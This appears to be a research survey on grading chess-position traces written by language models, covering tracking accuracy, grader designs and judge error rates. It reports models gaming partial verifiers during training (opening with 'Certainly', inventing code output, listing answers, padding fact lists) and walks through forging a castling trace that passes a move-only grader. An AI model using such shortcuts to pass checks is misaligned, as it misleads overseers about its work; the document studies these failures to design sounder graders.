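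A current model can misread a position even when it is given the whole board. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes made mistakes in reading a FEN position, for example by putting a knight on the wrong square or inventing a piece. They then gave two other models a list of the pieces and their squares along with the questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 24.1% to 31.0%. The list only repeated information already in the FEN position, so the gain came from making that information easier to read.

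The test closest to writing a trace is in Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*. A model receives a position and a move, and has to write the next position. Kim and colleagues compared FEN with a text diagram of eight rows of eight symbols, with dots for empty squares. Without extra training, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B reached 47.4% accuracy with diagrams and 3.9% with FEN.

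They then trained versions of the model on this task with short or long written reasoning. The longer responses were more than twice the length of the short ones. The table gives the share of positions that each version wrote exactly right:

| Input and output | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| FEN to FEN | 53.9% | 61.3% |
| Diagram to diagram | 93.4% | 71.3% |
| FEN to FEN, with a diagram in between | 82.4% | 91.2% |

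A likely reason FEN is harder is the way it records empty squares, though Kim and colleagues do not try to explain the difference. In the Ruy Lopez, the bishop's move f1b5 changes the fifth rank from `4p3` to `1B2p3`, because the bishop splits a run of four empty squares into runs of one and two. On the first rank, `RNBQKB1R` becomes `RNBQK2R`, because the empty square on f1 joins the one on g1. In a diagram, the same move changes only two symbols and leaves the rest in place.

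Qwen3-8B often drew a diagram before reasoning about a FEN position, without being told to. The last row of the table shows how much this step can help, since both versions in that row read and write FEN but update the position on a diagram.

A trace can use board diagrams instead of FEN. A diagram takes about 70 characters with line breaks, little more than a FEN line. It shows only the pieces, so the writer would have to add the side to move, the castling rights and the en passant square. A one-step check works equally well on either form.

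Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters entirely on text about board games (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*). Given a position and a move, the model can write the resulting position, along with legal moves and estimates of how good they are. Its main format gives every square its own token in a fixed place, unlike FEN, which shortens runs of empty squares to a number.

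Schultz and colleagues used this model to search through possible continuations without a chess program to track the board. The model produced each position in the search by updating an earlier one. The system reached grandmaster level while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, so its positions must have been accurate enough to support strong play. The researchers describe its errors as minimal. Their software discards any output that breaks the required format, but it does not catch a false position written in the correct format.

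Extensive training on a single task probably explains much of the gap between specialised and general models. Walker and Lyons's training data contained about 680 million positions, while Kim and colleagues trained on at most a few hundred thousand examples. Neither test had a general-purpose model write a position after every ply of a full game, which a trace requires.

### Illegal moves by current models

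Illegal moves give indirect evidence of how well a model follows the board. In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's data science competition platform, held a chess tournament for language models. The Spectator reported that most of the games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that many leading models still struggled to complete games or win consistently against a weak opponent. Models that reasoned in writing did clearly better than those that did not.

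More recent figures come from a weak source, *ChessBench* (2026), which is Claude's July 2026 summary of results from a benchmark website. Its "coherence" score multiplies the share of moves that were legal by the share of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 0.764.

The share of games without an illegal move is at least this product. Therefore, at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games and at most 23.6% of Claude Fable 5's contained an illegal move. The true figures are probably close to these limits if a game ends at its first illegal move, because one illegal move among dozens hardly lowers the share of legal moves. Models released later in 2026 may do better.

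A model that makes an illegal move may still know where every piece stands and have simply overlooked a pin. The summary also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, but it does not describe the test. Even if the figures are right, they can't show whether the model had misread the position or misapplied the rules, because a list of legal moves already takes both into account.

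A model can play a legal move even if it has tracked other pieces incorrectly, so a low rate of illegal moves doesn't prove that it tracks positions well. If the model wrote out the position after every move, the error would appear in the text, and checking that position against the previous one and the move played would find it.

### How accurate a writer has to be

Suppose a writer gets each ply right with probability p and errors are independent. An 80-ply trace is then faultless with probability p⁸⁰. For a 90% chance of a faultless trace, p has to be 0.9^(1/80), or about 99.87%, which allows only about one mistake in every 760 plies.

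A small drop in accuracy per ply greatly reduces the share of traces with no errors. At 99% per ply, only 45% of 80-ply traces are error-free. At 93.4%, the best result in Kim and colleagues' table, about 0.4% are. A model that was right 97% of the time over stretches of eight plies, the average length in Wen and colleagues' tracking tasks, would complete ten such stretches without an error only 74% of the time. Longer games require even higher accuracy, because the acceptable error rate per ply is inversely proportional to the length of the game.

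Walker and Lyons's results show that real errors are not independent. In random games of human length, their transformer got 97.38% of positions right. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 16% chance of tracking a 69-ply game without a mistake, but it tracked 77% of the games without one. For Mamba-3, the corresponding figures are 51% and 89%. Game lengths vary, which raises the estimates for independent errors somewhat, but not nearly enough to match the observed results.

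The errors are concentrated in a minority of games. In games where the transformer made any mistake, it got about eight positions wrong on average. If it misplaces a rook in one position, it is likely to misplace it again in the next, and this can continue until a later move involves that rook or its square.

Some games are harder than others. Suppose a writer is perfect in half of all games and 98% accurate per ply in the rest. Its average accuracy per ply is 99%, but about 60% of its 80-ply traces have no errors, compared with 45% for a writer that is 99% accurate in every game.

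When a model writes a trace, a mistake is likely to last even longer, because the model builds the next position from the wrong one. A model that updates the previous position correctly 99.87% of the time but never recovers from a mistake produces a faultless 80-ply trace 90% of the time. Every position after a mistake is also false, so about 95% of all its positions are true. If each position were independently correct 95% of the time, fewer than 2% of the traces would be faultless.

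A better way to predict the share of faultless traces is to measure how often the writer gets the next position right when all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities across all plies gives the exact chance of a faultless trace, without assuming independence. Kim and colleagues' test measures something close to this, because the model always starts from a true position. But their test positions came from a large database, so the average may differ for a particular set of games.

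Accuracy after a mistake depends on which pieces move next. In the Ruy Lopez trace that wrongly puts White's knight on h3 instead of f3, the next plies still pass their checks. If the game then continues f3e5, no correct update exists because the written position has no piece on f3. The model must either stop or write a position that breaks the rules. A model that still has the move list may recover the knight's true square, f3, and put it on e5. The written positions may then be correct again, but this ply also fails its check because the knight could not legally have reached e5 from h3.

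## What a grader gains and risks by trusting written positions

A writer can record a wrong position by accident, and a wrong position can make an illegal game look legal. If a grader checks that each move is legal in the position written before it, but not that the move produces the next written position, a game with wrong positions can pass at every ply.

### An illegal castling move

Take the game 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5 4.Rg1 Nf6 5.Rh1 d6 6.O-O, where O-O is the scoresheet notation for castling kingside. In UCI form it has 11 plies:

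`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 f8c5 h1g1 g8f6 g1h1 d7d6 e1g1`

White's rook moves from h1 to g1 at ply 7 and back at ply 9. The move to g1 permanently removes White's right to castle kingside, so castling on the last ply is illegal. It would otherwise be legal, because f1 and g1 are empty and no black piece attacks e1, f1 or g1.

Suppose a writer wants this game to pass. The writer correctly drops the kingside right after ply 7 but puts it back after ply 9. Up to ply 8 the false trace is the same as the true one, and both have this position:

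`r1bqk2r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/2b1p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK1R1 w Qkq - 6 5`

After g1h1, the true position is:

`r1bqk2r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/2b1p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b Qkq - 7 5`

The false trace has this instead:

`r1bqk2r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/2b1p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 7 5`

The only difference is the letter `K`. The false trace keeps it after d7d6, where the line ends `w KQkq - 0 6` instead of `w Qkq - 0 6`. White can castle from that position, and the trace ends with the king on g1 and the rook on f1:

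`r1bqk2r/ppp2ppp/2np1n2/2b1p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQ1RK1 b kq - 1 6`

A grader who checked these positions one at a time would not find the fault. Another game, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Be2 Bc5 4.Bd3 Nf6 5.Bc4, reaches the same position as the false ninth one, including both counters, and in that game neither the king nor the rook has moved. Black can then play d6 and White can castle, so the last two positions are legal too. A less careful forger would leave the `K` in place throughout. The position after 4.Rg1 would then include a right to castle with a rook that is not on h1, and a grader could reject that position without reading any other.

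### Four graders

Four graders could judge this trace. The costs in the table are for an 80-ply game.

| Grader | What it reads | Cost | False traces it accepts | The castling trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-position | The last position, about 60 characters | One look | Any that end in a plausible position | Accepts |
| Move-only: is each move legal in the position written before it? | Moves and positions, about 5,400 characters | 80 legality tests, all at once if needed | Any that change the positions between moves so that every move is legal | Accepts all 11 plies |
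| Full-check: the one-step check on every ply | Moves and positions, about 5,400 characters | 80 legality tests and 80 comparisons, all at once if needed | None | Rejects at ply 9 |
| Replay | Moves only, about 400 characters | 80 updates, one after another | False traces of legal games, unless it also compares the positions | Rejects at ply 11 |

The final-position grader cannot determine how the pieces got where they are. The same problem arises in household tasks such as packing a gift basket. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) describes an engine that checks plans for such tasks by carrying out each action in turn. If a plan puts a candle into the basket without first opening the basket, the result may still meet part of the goal, but the engine records that the basket was closed.

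The move-only grader is nearly as easy to fool, though it seems much stricter. In the castling trace, g1h1 is legal in the eighth position, d7d6 in the false ninth and e1g1 in the false tenth. The grader accepts all three moves because it doesn't check how the `K` got back to e1.

This grader would accept almost any list of moves if the writer chose the positions freely. The UCI format allows 20,480 moves, but Walker and Lyons found only 1,968 of them in 10 million human games, and the same 1,968 in 10,000 random games. These are all the moves that a queen or knight could make on an empty board, plus the promotions. To pass a move such as a1h8, the writer needs only a position with a queen on a1 and an open diagonal. The first ply has to be legal in the real starting position, but after that the writer can rearrange the board before every move.

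Someone might still choose the move-only grader because it is lenient. If a writer copies a halfmove clock wrongly in an otherwise correct trace of a legal game, the full-check grader rejects the trace, but the move-only grader accepts it. The full check could reject more than half of the 80-ply traces even from a writer that is 99% accurate per ply, and the move-only grader would accept many of those.

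Trusting the written positions saves little computing. A grader already has to make each move on a board to test whether it leaves the king under attack. The full check then only compares that board and a few other fields with the next written position. If the check ignores draws, leaving the two move counters out of the comparison is a safer way to be lenient.

A grader that compared only the 64 squares would accept the castling trace, because every piece stands where the moves put it and the only false information is in the castling field.

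The full-check grader finds one fault, at ply 9, where the castling rights change from `Qkq` to `KQkq`. No move can restore a castling right. Every other ply passes, including the castling move.

### A valid trace is not a record of how the model reasoned

A valid trace proves that a game is legal, however the model produced the trace. The model might have computed each position from the previous one, copied the lines from a chess program, or reached a verdict of "legal" before writing the positions.

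A grader can check whether a trace is valid by reading it, because validity depends only on the text and the rules of chess. A trace is faithful if it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer, and testing that requires studying the model.

*State over Tokens* (2025) makes a related distinction between reasoning tokens and reasoning text. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass of the model to the next. The text is what a reader takes those tokens to mean in English, which may be a poor guide to how the model uses them. A chess trace is unusual because the rules give every character an exact meaning for the reader, but the model may still use the characters differently or ignore them.

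Someone could change a written position, for example by moving a knight to the wrong square, and see what the model writes next. The next position may show whether the model relies on the written positions or goes back to the move list. The same test could show whether the model's verdict on the game's legality depends on the written positions at all.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) ran this kind of test on a chess model that reasons partly in vectors instead of words. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, chose a legal move 61% of the time after training. Replacing its intermediate vectors with a single fixed vector or with random noise made no measurable difference, and removing them lowered the rate slightly. Only replacing them with zeros caused a large drop, to 9%. Kshirsagar concludes that the intermediate steps helped mainly by shaping the model's weights during training. A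 model that writes out positions instead of using vectors may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a model trained with intermediate steps doesn't necessarily depend on their content.

Written reasoning can also be inconsistent with the answer that follows it. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play chess. When they taught it to predict the single best move before reinforcement learning, its reasoning afterward was inconsistent with the moves it chose. Starting instead with the best line of play, 4 to 6 plies long, made the model about as strong, and its reasoning matched its moves.

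A grader can avoid this problem by ignoring the model's verdict and relying only on the trace. If the trace is valid, the game is legal, even if the model calls it illegal.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

To save the effort of checking a trace, a grader might assume that a correct answer comes from a valid one. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Beyond Semantics* by training transformers from scratch, each with about 380 million parameters, to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. Before giving the path, a model wrote out a search in the style of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that keeps one list of squares to explore and another of squares it has finished with.

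This format let a program check every step. The program carried out the operations in the trace and rejected the trace at the first impossible one, such as entering a wall or finishing with a square that was not on the list to explore. It also rejected any trace that led to a different path from the one the model gave. The researchers checked separately whether the path was correct.

They also trained models on swapped traces, where each example had the right path for its maze but a search from a different maze. These models learned to write properly formatted traces that had nothing to do with the problem.

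The table shows each model's results before and after reinforcement learning, on the kind of maze it was trained on. Wilson mazes have no loops, while scattered mazes have walls placed at random.

| Training data | Correct paths before | Valid traces among them | Correct paths after | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, true traces | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
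| Scattered mazes, true traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Scattered mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on Wilson mazes without traces found only 10.0% of the paths. Writing a trace therefore helped a great deal, but a trace from the wrong maze helped just as much. In the scattered mazes, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths by 33 percentage points, while the share of those correct paths that had valid traces fell by almost half.

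The gap also widened on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on Wilson mazes that A* solves in 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes that need 4,000 to 4,500. It solved 16.2% of them, and only about half of those solutions had a valid trace.

These results are limited partly by a strict standard, under which one bad step or malformed token makes the whole trace invalid. Malformed text was the most common fault, affecting about 36% of outputs from the Wilson model trained on true traces, across all kinds of test maze.

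The share of valid traces may also vary between training runs. On scattered mazes, the reported share is 81.1% in the first run and 58.9% in the second. For each of the five kinds of maze, however, the second run's figure is just below the share of correct paths, so these figures may be shares of all mazes rather than of correct paths. In that case, 91% to 98% of the correct paths had valid traces.

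Results for a larger, pretrained model are more favourable to true traces. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. On three kinds of maze without loops, all its correct answers came with valid traces. Traces made little difference on Wilson mazes, where a version trained on paths alone scored 99.7%. But the content of the traces mattered on unfamiliar mazes with longer corridors, where the version trained on true traces scored 99.3%, against 78.2% with no traces and 76.6% with swapped ones.

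With the mazes, a grader can easily check a path against the maze without looking at the search, so an invalid trace doesn't affect its verdict on the path. A shallow grader of chess games has no such independent check and has to rely on the written positions.

Similar mismatches occur in ordinary mathematical reasoning. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a 2024 benchmark in which the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on final answers made the steps in solutions to school mathematics problems more coherent, but cautions that coherent steps do not amount to a valid solution.

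Consistency between consecutive steps is stronger evidence of correctness in a chess trace than in a mathematical solution, because each position contains everything needed for the next step. A sentence in a mathematical solution rarely contains that much, so it can follow from the previous sentence and still depend on an earlier mistake.

### Training a model against a partial check

A gap in a grader matters more if its scores are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the program accepts some wrong answers, training can make those more likely too.

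The closest parallel to the move-only grader is an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the scoring program checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the program accepted 99.4% of the answers, though only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues made the shortcut easy to find. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, and 30% of the examples in earlier fine-tuning were wrong answers of this kind that the grader accepts. The experiment therefore shows how far training can amplify a shortcut the model has already learned, not how often models find one on their own. Using the true verdict on a quarter of the accepted answers during training was enough to raise the share of correct answers to 95.2%.

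They also prove that you cannot find the errors a grader accepts by looking only at its own records. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the records look the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. In the castling game, for example, the move-only grader's log shows 11 passes out of 11, just as it would for a legal game.

The likely damage depends on the kind of error the grader makes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a scoring program they had designed to make mistakes. Random mistakes slowed training but had little effect on the final result, while consistent ones could do lasting harm. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and stopped improving early. When the program accepted any answer containing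 "python", the model learned to write code with an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, because a model can learn to produce the answers that the program misjudges. Testing a move-only grader on honest traces could mislead for the same reason. Such traces seldom restore a lost castling right, so the grader would look accurate until training rewarded a model for restoring one.

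Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by naming the facts that decided it. When the scoring program checked only whether the named facts were enough to determine the decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones, the model learned to name more facts, as many as eight where three would do. Its reported score reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

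A model trained against the move-only grader could gain by writing `KQkq` on every line, since a position that keeps every castling right never forbids castling because of an earlier move. Similarly, a list that names every fact is always sufficient. In further runs by Arunkumar and colleagues, the insufficient check did some harm in all 10 cases. The harm was statistically clear in 7, but its size varied.

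They also tested a program that checked only the final decision, much as a final-position grader checks only the end of a game. The model's decisions were already right, so nearly every answer got full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The model's true score ended at 0.714.

Partial checks do not always do measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs, using either about 3 tests per task or about 105. The smaller suites accepted many wrong programs. In the main experiment, they accepted 2,821 programs that failed the larger suites, and roughly half of these were in fact wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the models trained with the larger suites were only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks, and the data ruled out a difference of more than about 0.75 points.

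Zhang's evidence suggests that the models kept making mistakes they had made before training and did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The gaps in those tests also differed from task to task, so there was no single trick to learn. The move-only grader has the same gap in every game, which makes it more like the digit task. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could give a different result.

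*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compared two training runs, one using a weak check and the other a stronger one. The models had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The weak check also accepted a list of the eastbound trains. The stronger check renamed the trains before testing the rule, so a list no longer worked. In the run with the weak check, the model increasingly wrote answers that only that check would accept, while the share of such answers stayed near zero in the run with the stronger check.

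Helff and colleagues also found shortcuts of this kind in released models. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All their tests used one family of logic puzzles, so these counts may not carry over to chess.

Even a grader that runs the full check can reward an illegal game if it gives credit for each ply that passes. The castling trace passes 10 of 11 one-step checks, so it would score 91%. An 80-ply game with a single false transition would score almost 99%, even though that transition could make the whole game illegal. The grader should therefore give the reward only if every check passes.

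Kshirsagar had a similar problem when training the chess model. An early version of the reward added points for a legal move to points for a good one. The model learned to get the easier points for legality, and its moves got worse. In the final version, an illegal move gets the lowest score, and quality counts only if the move is legal.

A model that cannot yet write long traces will rarely earn an all-or-nothing reward, which becomes risky if the model can also earn a reward without writing a trace. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a setup that rewards a model for claiming, without a certificate, that a statement can be derived, whether or not the claim is true. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. By the same reasoning, a grader that rewards the bare verdict "legal" gives a model that writes poor traces an incentive to skip them.

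*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes training in which models write a plan as a series of states and actions, and a separate program checks whether each action was allowed and had the stated effects. The move-only grader checks only whether each move was allowed. That separate program can also report which condition failed, which gives the model more to learn from than a pass or fail.

### If a program can replay the game

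For an ordinary chess game, anyone who has the moves and can run a chess program is better off replaying the game than relying on written positions. The program can replay the moves at once, and it does not use the written positions, so a false position cannot make it accept an illegal game and a copying mistake cannot make it reject a legal one.

Researchers who need reliable answers compute the positions themselves. Walker and Lyons used python-chess to replay their 10 million games and obtain the true positions. The test program in *LLM Chess* keeps its own board instead of relying on the model's account. In one example, a model playing Black tries b6c5, and the program replies that the move is illegal and gives the current position in FEN, which shows a white knight on b6.

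Replay and traces can also be combined. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that reads stories about what people know and believe. A language model turns each event into a formal action, and a program rejects any action that is impossible at that point before it affects later states. The program also writes the states, so the model that answers questions about the story does not have to rely on states written by another model.

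Written positions still have uses, such as showing where a model went wrong. Replaying the castling game finds the first illegal move at ply 11, while the full check flags ply 9, where the writer restored the castling right. If the restoration was an honest mistake, a developer needs to know about ply 9, because the model applied the castling rule correctly to a position it had recorded wrongly. Comparing the written positions with a replay would locate the mistake just as well, but the model would still have to write the positions.

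Written positions also let several checkers work at the same time. This makes no practical difference in chess, where each step takes a tiny fraction of a second, but it could matter for a task with 80 steps that each take an expert a minute to check. If the state after every step is written down, 80 experts could finish in about a minute. Without the written states, they would have to work through the steps in order, which takes 80 minutes even if many experts are available.

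The most important case is a judge that cannot run code, such as a language model without tools. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, when commenting on chess games without tools, wrote plausible continuations that became inconsistent after several moves. Giving models access to legality checks and the current board removed most basic errors. This supports the objection where tools are available, but it also shows why a judge without them should not have to track the whole game from the moves alone.

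With a trace, a judge can answer a short question about each ply. Some of these questions require almost no chess knowledge. The castling field can lose letters during a game but never gain them, so a judge can find the fault at ply 9 by comparing `Qkq` with `KQkq`. Other questions are harder, such as whether a move exposes the king to check, and a judge that misreads a position can still give the wrong answer.

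Writing down every position does not help much unless the grader also knows which changes a single move allows. In the experiments on stories, the system became unreliable when the model had to infer what each event changes instead of using predefined rules.

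## Checking a sample, using an unreliable judge, and settling a dispute

A grader that correctly runs the one-step check on every ply never accepts an illegal game. Many graders, though, check only some of the plies to save time, or leave the checks to a judge that sometimes gets one wrong. A judge may also have to decide between two contradictory traces of the same game without time to read either in full.

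### Checking some of the plies

A single false transition is enough to make an illegal game pass. If a grader picks k of a game's T plies at random and runs the one-step check on each, the grader has a k/T chance of finding that transition. Checking 10 of 80 plies gives a 12.5% chance, and reaching 90% takes 72 checks. In a 300-ply game, 10 checks find the false transition about 3% of the time.

Sampling works badly when a trace contains a single false transition. The positions before it are correct and every later transition is legal, so a sample catches the error only if it includes that one ply.

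Sampling is more useful for judging a writer than for judging a game. If a writer puts one false transition in each of 20 games and cannot predict which plies the grader will check, checking 10 plies per game has a 93% chance of finding at least one false transition. Finding one may be enough reason to stop trusting the writer, but most of the other illegal games will go undetected.

Some other kinds of claim are much easier to check by sampling. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 experts support a conclusion, a few misreported votes don't matter, and a lie large enough to reverse the majority will show up in a modest sample. A verdict on legality is not robust, because one wrong answer out of 80 is enough to reverse it. The paper cites a proof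 that no interactive proof system can handle every computation that relies on a black box, such as human judgement. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify them all.

### Encoding a record so that a few checks are enough

Because the rules of chess are not a black box, the writer can encode the record so that one false transition spoils most of it. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) proves that this is possible for every computation and every formal mathematical proof. Its checker reads a few random places in the encoded proof, and its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects a wrong one with high probability.

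A small example shows why encoding helps. Suppose a record has 11 bits, one for each successive position, and a bit is 1 if White still has the right to castle kingside. The bits may change from 1 to 0 but never back. A forger writes 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 1, as in the false castling trace. Only the change from 0 back to 1 is illegal, so checking one of the ten transitions at random finds the fault 10% of the time.

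All arithmetic is now modulo the prime 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100. Exactly one polynomial p of degree at most 10 takes the 11 bits as its values at 0, 1, …, 10. The writer records the value of p at all 101 numbers. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so changing one bit of the original record changes at least 91 of the 101 entries.

The castling rule becomes an equation. The product p(x+1)·(1 − p(x)) is 1 if a 0 is followed by a 1, and otherwise 0, so it has to be 0 for x = 0, 1, …, 9. That is the case exactly when some polynomial q satisfies

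p(x+1)·(1 − p(x)) = q(x)·x(x−1)(x−2)⋯(x−9).

The writer also records q, and the checker tests the equation at one random x, reading only three entries. If the original bits break the rule, no q makes the two sides equal everywhere. Both sides have degree at most 20, so they agree at no more than 20 of the 101 points, and one random test finds the fault at least 80% of the time.

This assumes that the recorded tables come from polynomials of low degree. A dishonest writer could fill them with anything, so the checker has to test for that too. With one variable, the number of entries the checker must read grows with the degree. Any 11 values fit some polynomial of degree at most 10, so testing for degree 10 takes at least 12 entries. Babai and colleagues avoid this by laying the record out on a grid with many coordinates and using a polynomial in many variables, with a low degree in each. A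 checker can recognise a table close to such a polynomial from relatively few entries.

They also use a sum in place of q. Each rule becomes an expression that is 0 if the rule holds, so all the rules hold if the squares of these expressions add up to 0 over the whole grid. The writer records partial sums in which some variables have fixed values. The checker then gives the variables random values one at a time and tests whether each partial sum fits the one before. If the claimed total is false, at every stage either the test fails or, almost certainly, the next claim is also false. When every variable has a value, the checker compares the last claim with the table itself. Finally, an error-correcting code spreads out the whole proof, so that a proof with even one wrong bit ends up more than 10% away from every correct one.

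The statement to be proved must also be encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise, as Babai and colleagues explain, the checker could accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. In chess, the writer could change a single move of the real game and prove that the altered game is legal, and a checker that reads only a few entries would probably not notice.

Plain FEN doesn't spread errors in this way. Each line of a trace repeats almost all of the previous position, but a forger can copy the false letter from line to line, so the later lines agree with each other and only one check fails.

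The encoding is not worth the trouble for an 80-ply game, because the whole trace has only 5,400 characters and a program that can encode it can also replay the game. The method cannot be used for judgements without exact rules. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems of this kind are false for computations that consult a black box.

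### False alarms add up

A judge that checks every ply can still reach the wrong verdict. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct transitions, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 55% of correct 80-ply traces. This is the same as the chance that a writer with 99% accuracy per ply makes at least one mistake in 80 plies, if its errors are also independent.

Missed faults do not build up over a long game as false alarms do. If the judge misses 5% of false transitions, at most 5% of traces with one false transition will pass, however long the game is. A judge for long traces therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, but a moderate miss rate may be acceptable.

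A majority vote among three independent judges cuts the false-alarm rate per ply from 1% to about 0.03%, because at least two have to make the same mistake. They reject only 2.4% of correct 80-ply traces, but need 240 judgements instead of 80. Asking a second judge only about the plies that the first one rejects takes far fewer judgements, with an average of 0.8 extra per correct trace. If the grader rejects a trace only when both judges object to the same ply, it rejects 0.8% of correct traces. But the two judges together miss nearly 10% of false transitions if each misses 5%.

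### How well models find the first wrong step

The closest measurements of how often language models make such mistakes come from mathematics. *FaithSieve* (2026) traces the task of finding the first wrong step back to the BIG-Bench Mistake benchmark. The best-known version is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024. A model reads a solution written in steps and either names the first wrong step or declares the whole solution correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves every solution scores zero.

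In September 2025, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar reported in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* that leading models struggled to find the first error in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution for comparison.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find the earliest error in step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Like the one-step check, its instructions do not count a step as an error if it applies valid reasoning to an earlier wrong result.

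A judge tested on short solutions can look more reliable than it would be on long records. Suppose it approves 97% of correct ten-step solutions. At the same rate of false alarms per step, it would reject about 22% of correct 80-step records.

Scores are lower on harder material. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling their 1,860 steps. Pandit and colleagues then compared two ways of finding the first error: asking a model for it directly, and asking for a verdict on every step. These are some of the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

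| Judge | Asked for the first error | Asked about every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |

The stronger models did better when they gave a verdict on every step, which a judge of a chess trace also has to do. Weak judges failed mainly by approving nearly everything. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of how well current judges perform.

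A judge can also reject a flawed solution but blame the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of mistake. This mistake matters to a developer who wants to repair the solution, but not to a grader who only needs a verdict. In the *Hard2Verify* tests, GPT-5 scored 89.5 for deciding whether a solution was entirely correct, about 20 points higher than its score for naming the first error directly.

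Other benchmarks use records of AI agents at work. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measures how often a model picks the same first bad step as human annotators in a tool-using agent's work. In *CatchBench* (2026), judges read the record of a failed run and name the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time, and repeated runs with newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, ranged from 45% to 50%.

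Chess transitions should be easier to judge than steps of either kind, because each check is self-contained. But models also misread FEN positions, and none of these benchmarks measures how often that would make a one-step check wrong.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Three votes help only as far as the judges' mistakes differ. Suppose again that each of three judges wrongly rejects 1% of correct transitions, but that some of these false alarms are common to all three:

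| Share of each judge's false alarms that all three have in common | Correct 80-ply traces rejected by majority vote |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| One in ten | 9.5% |
| Half | 33% |
| All | 55% |

Even a small overlap removes much of the benefit. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a general formula. If K judges each err with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

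ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

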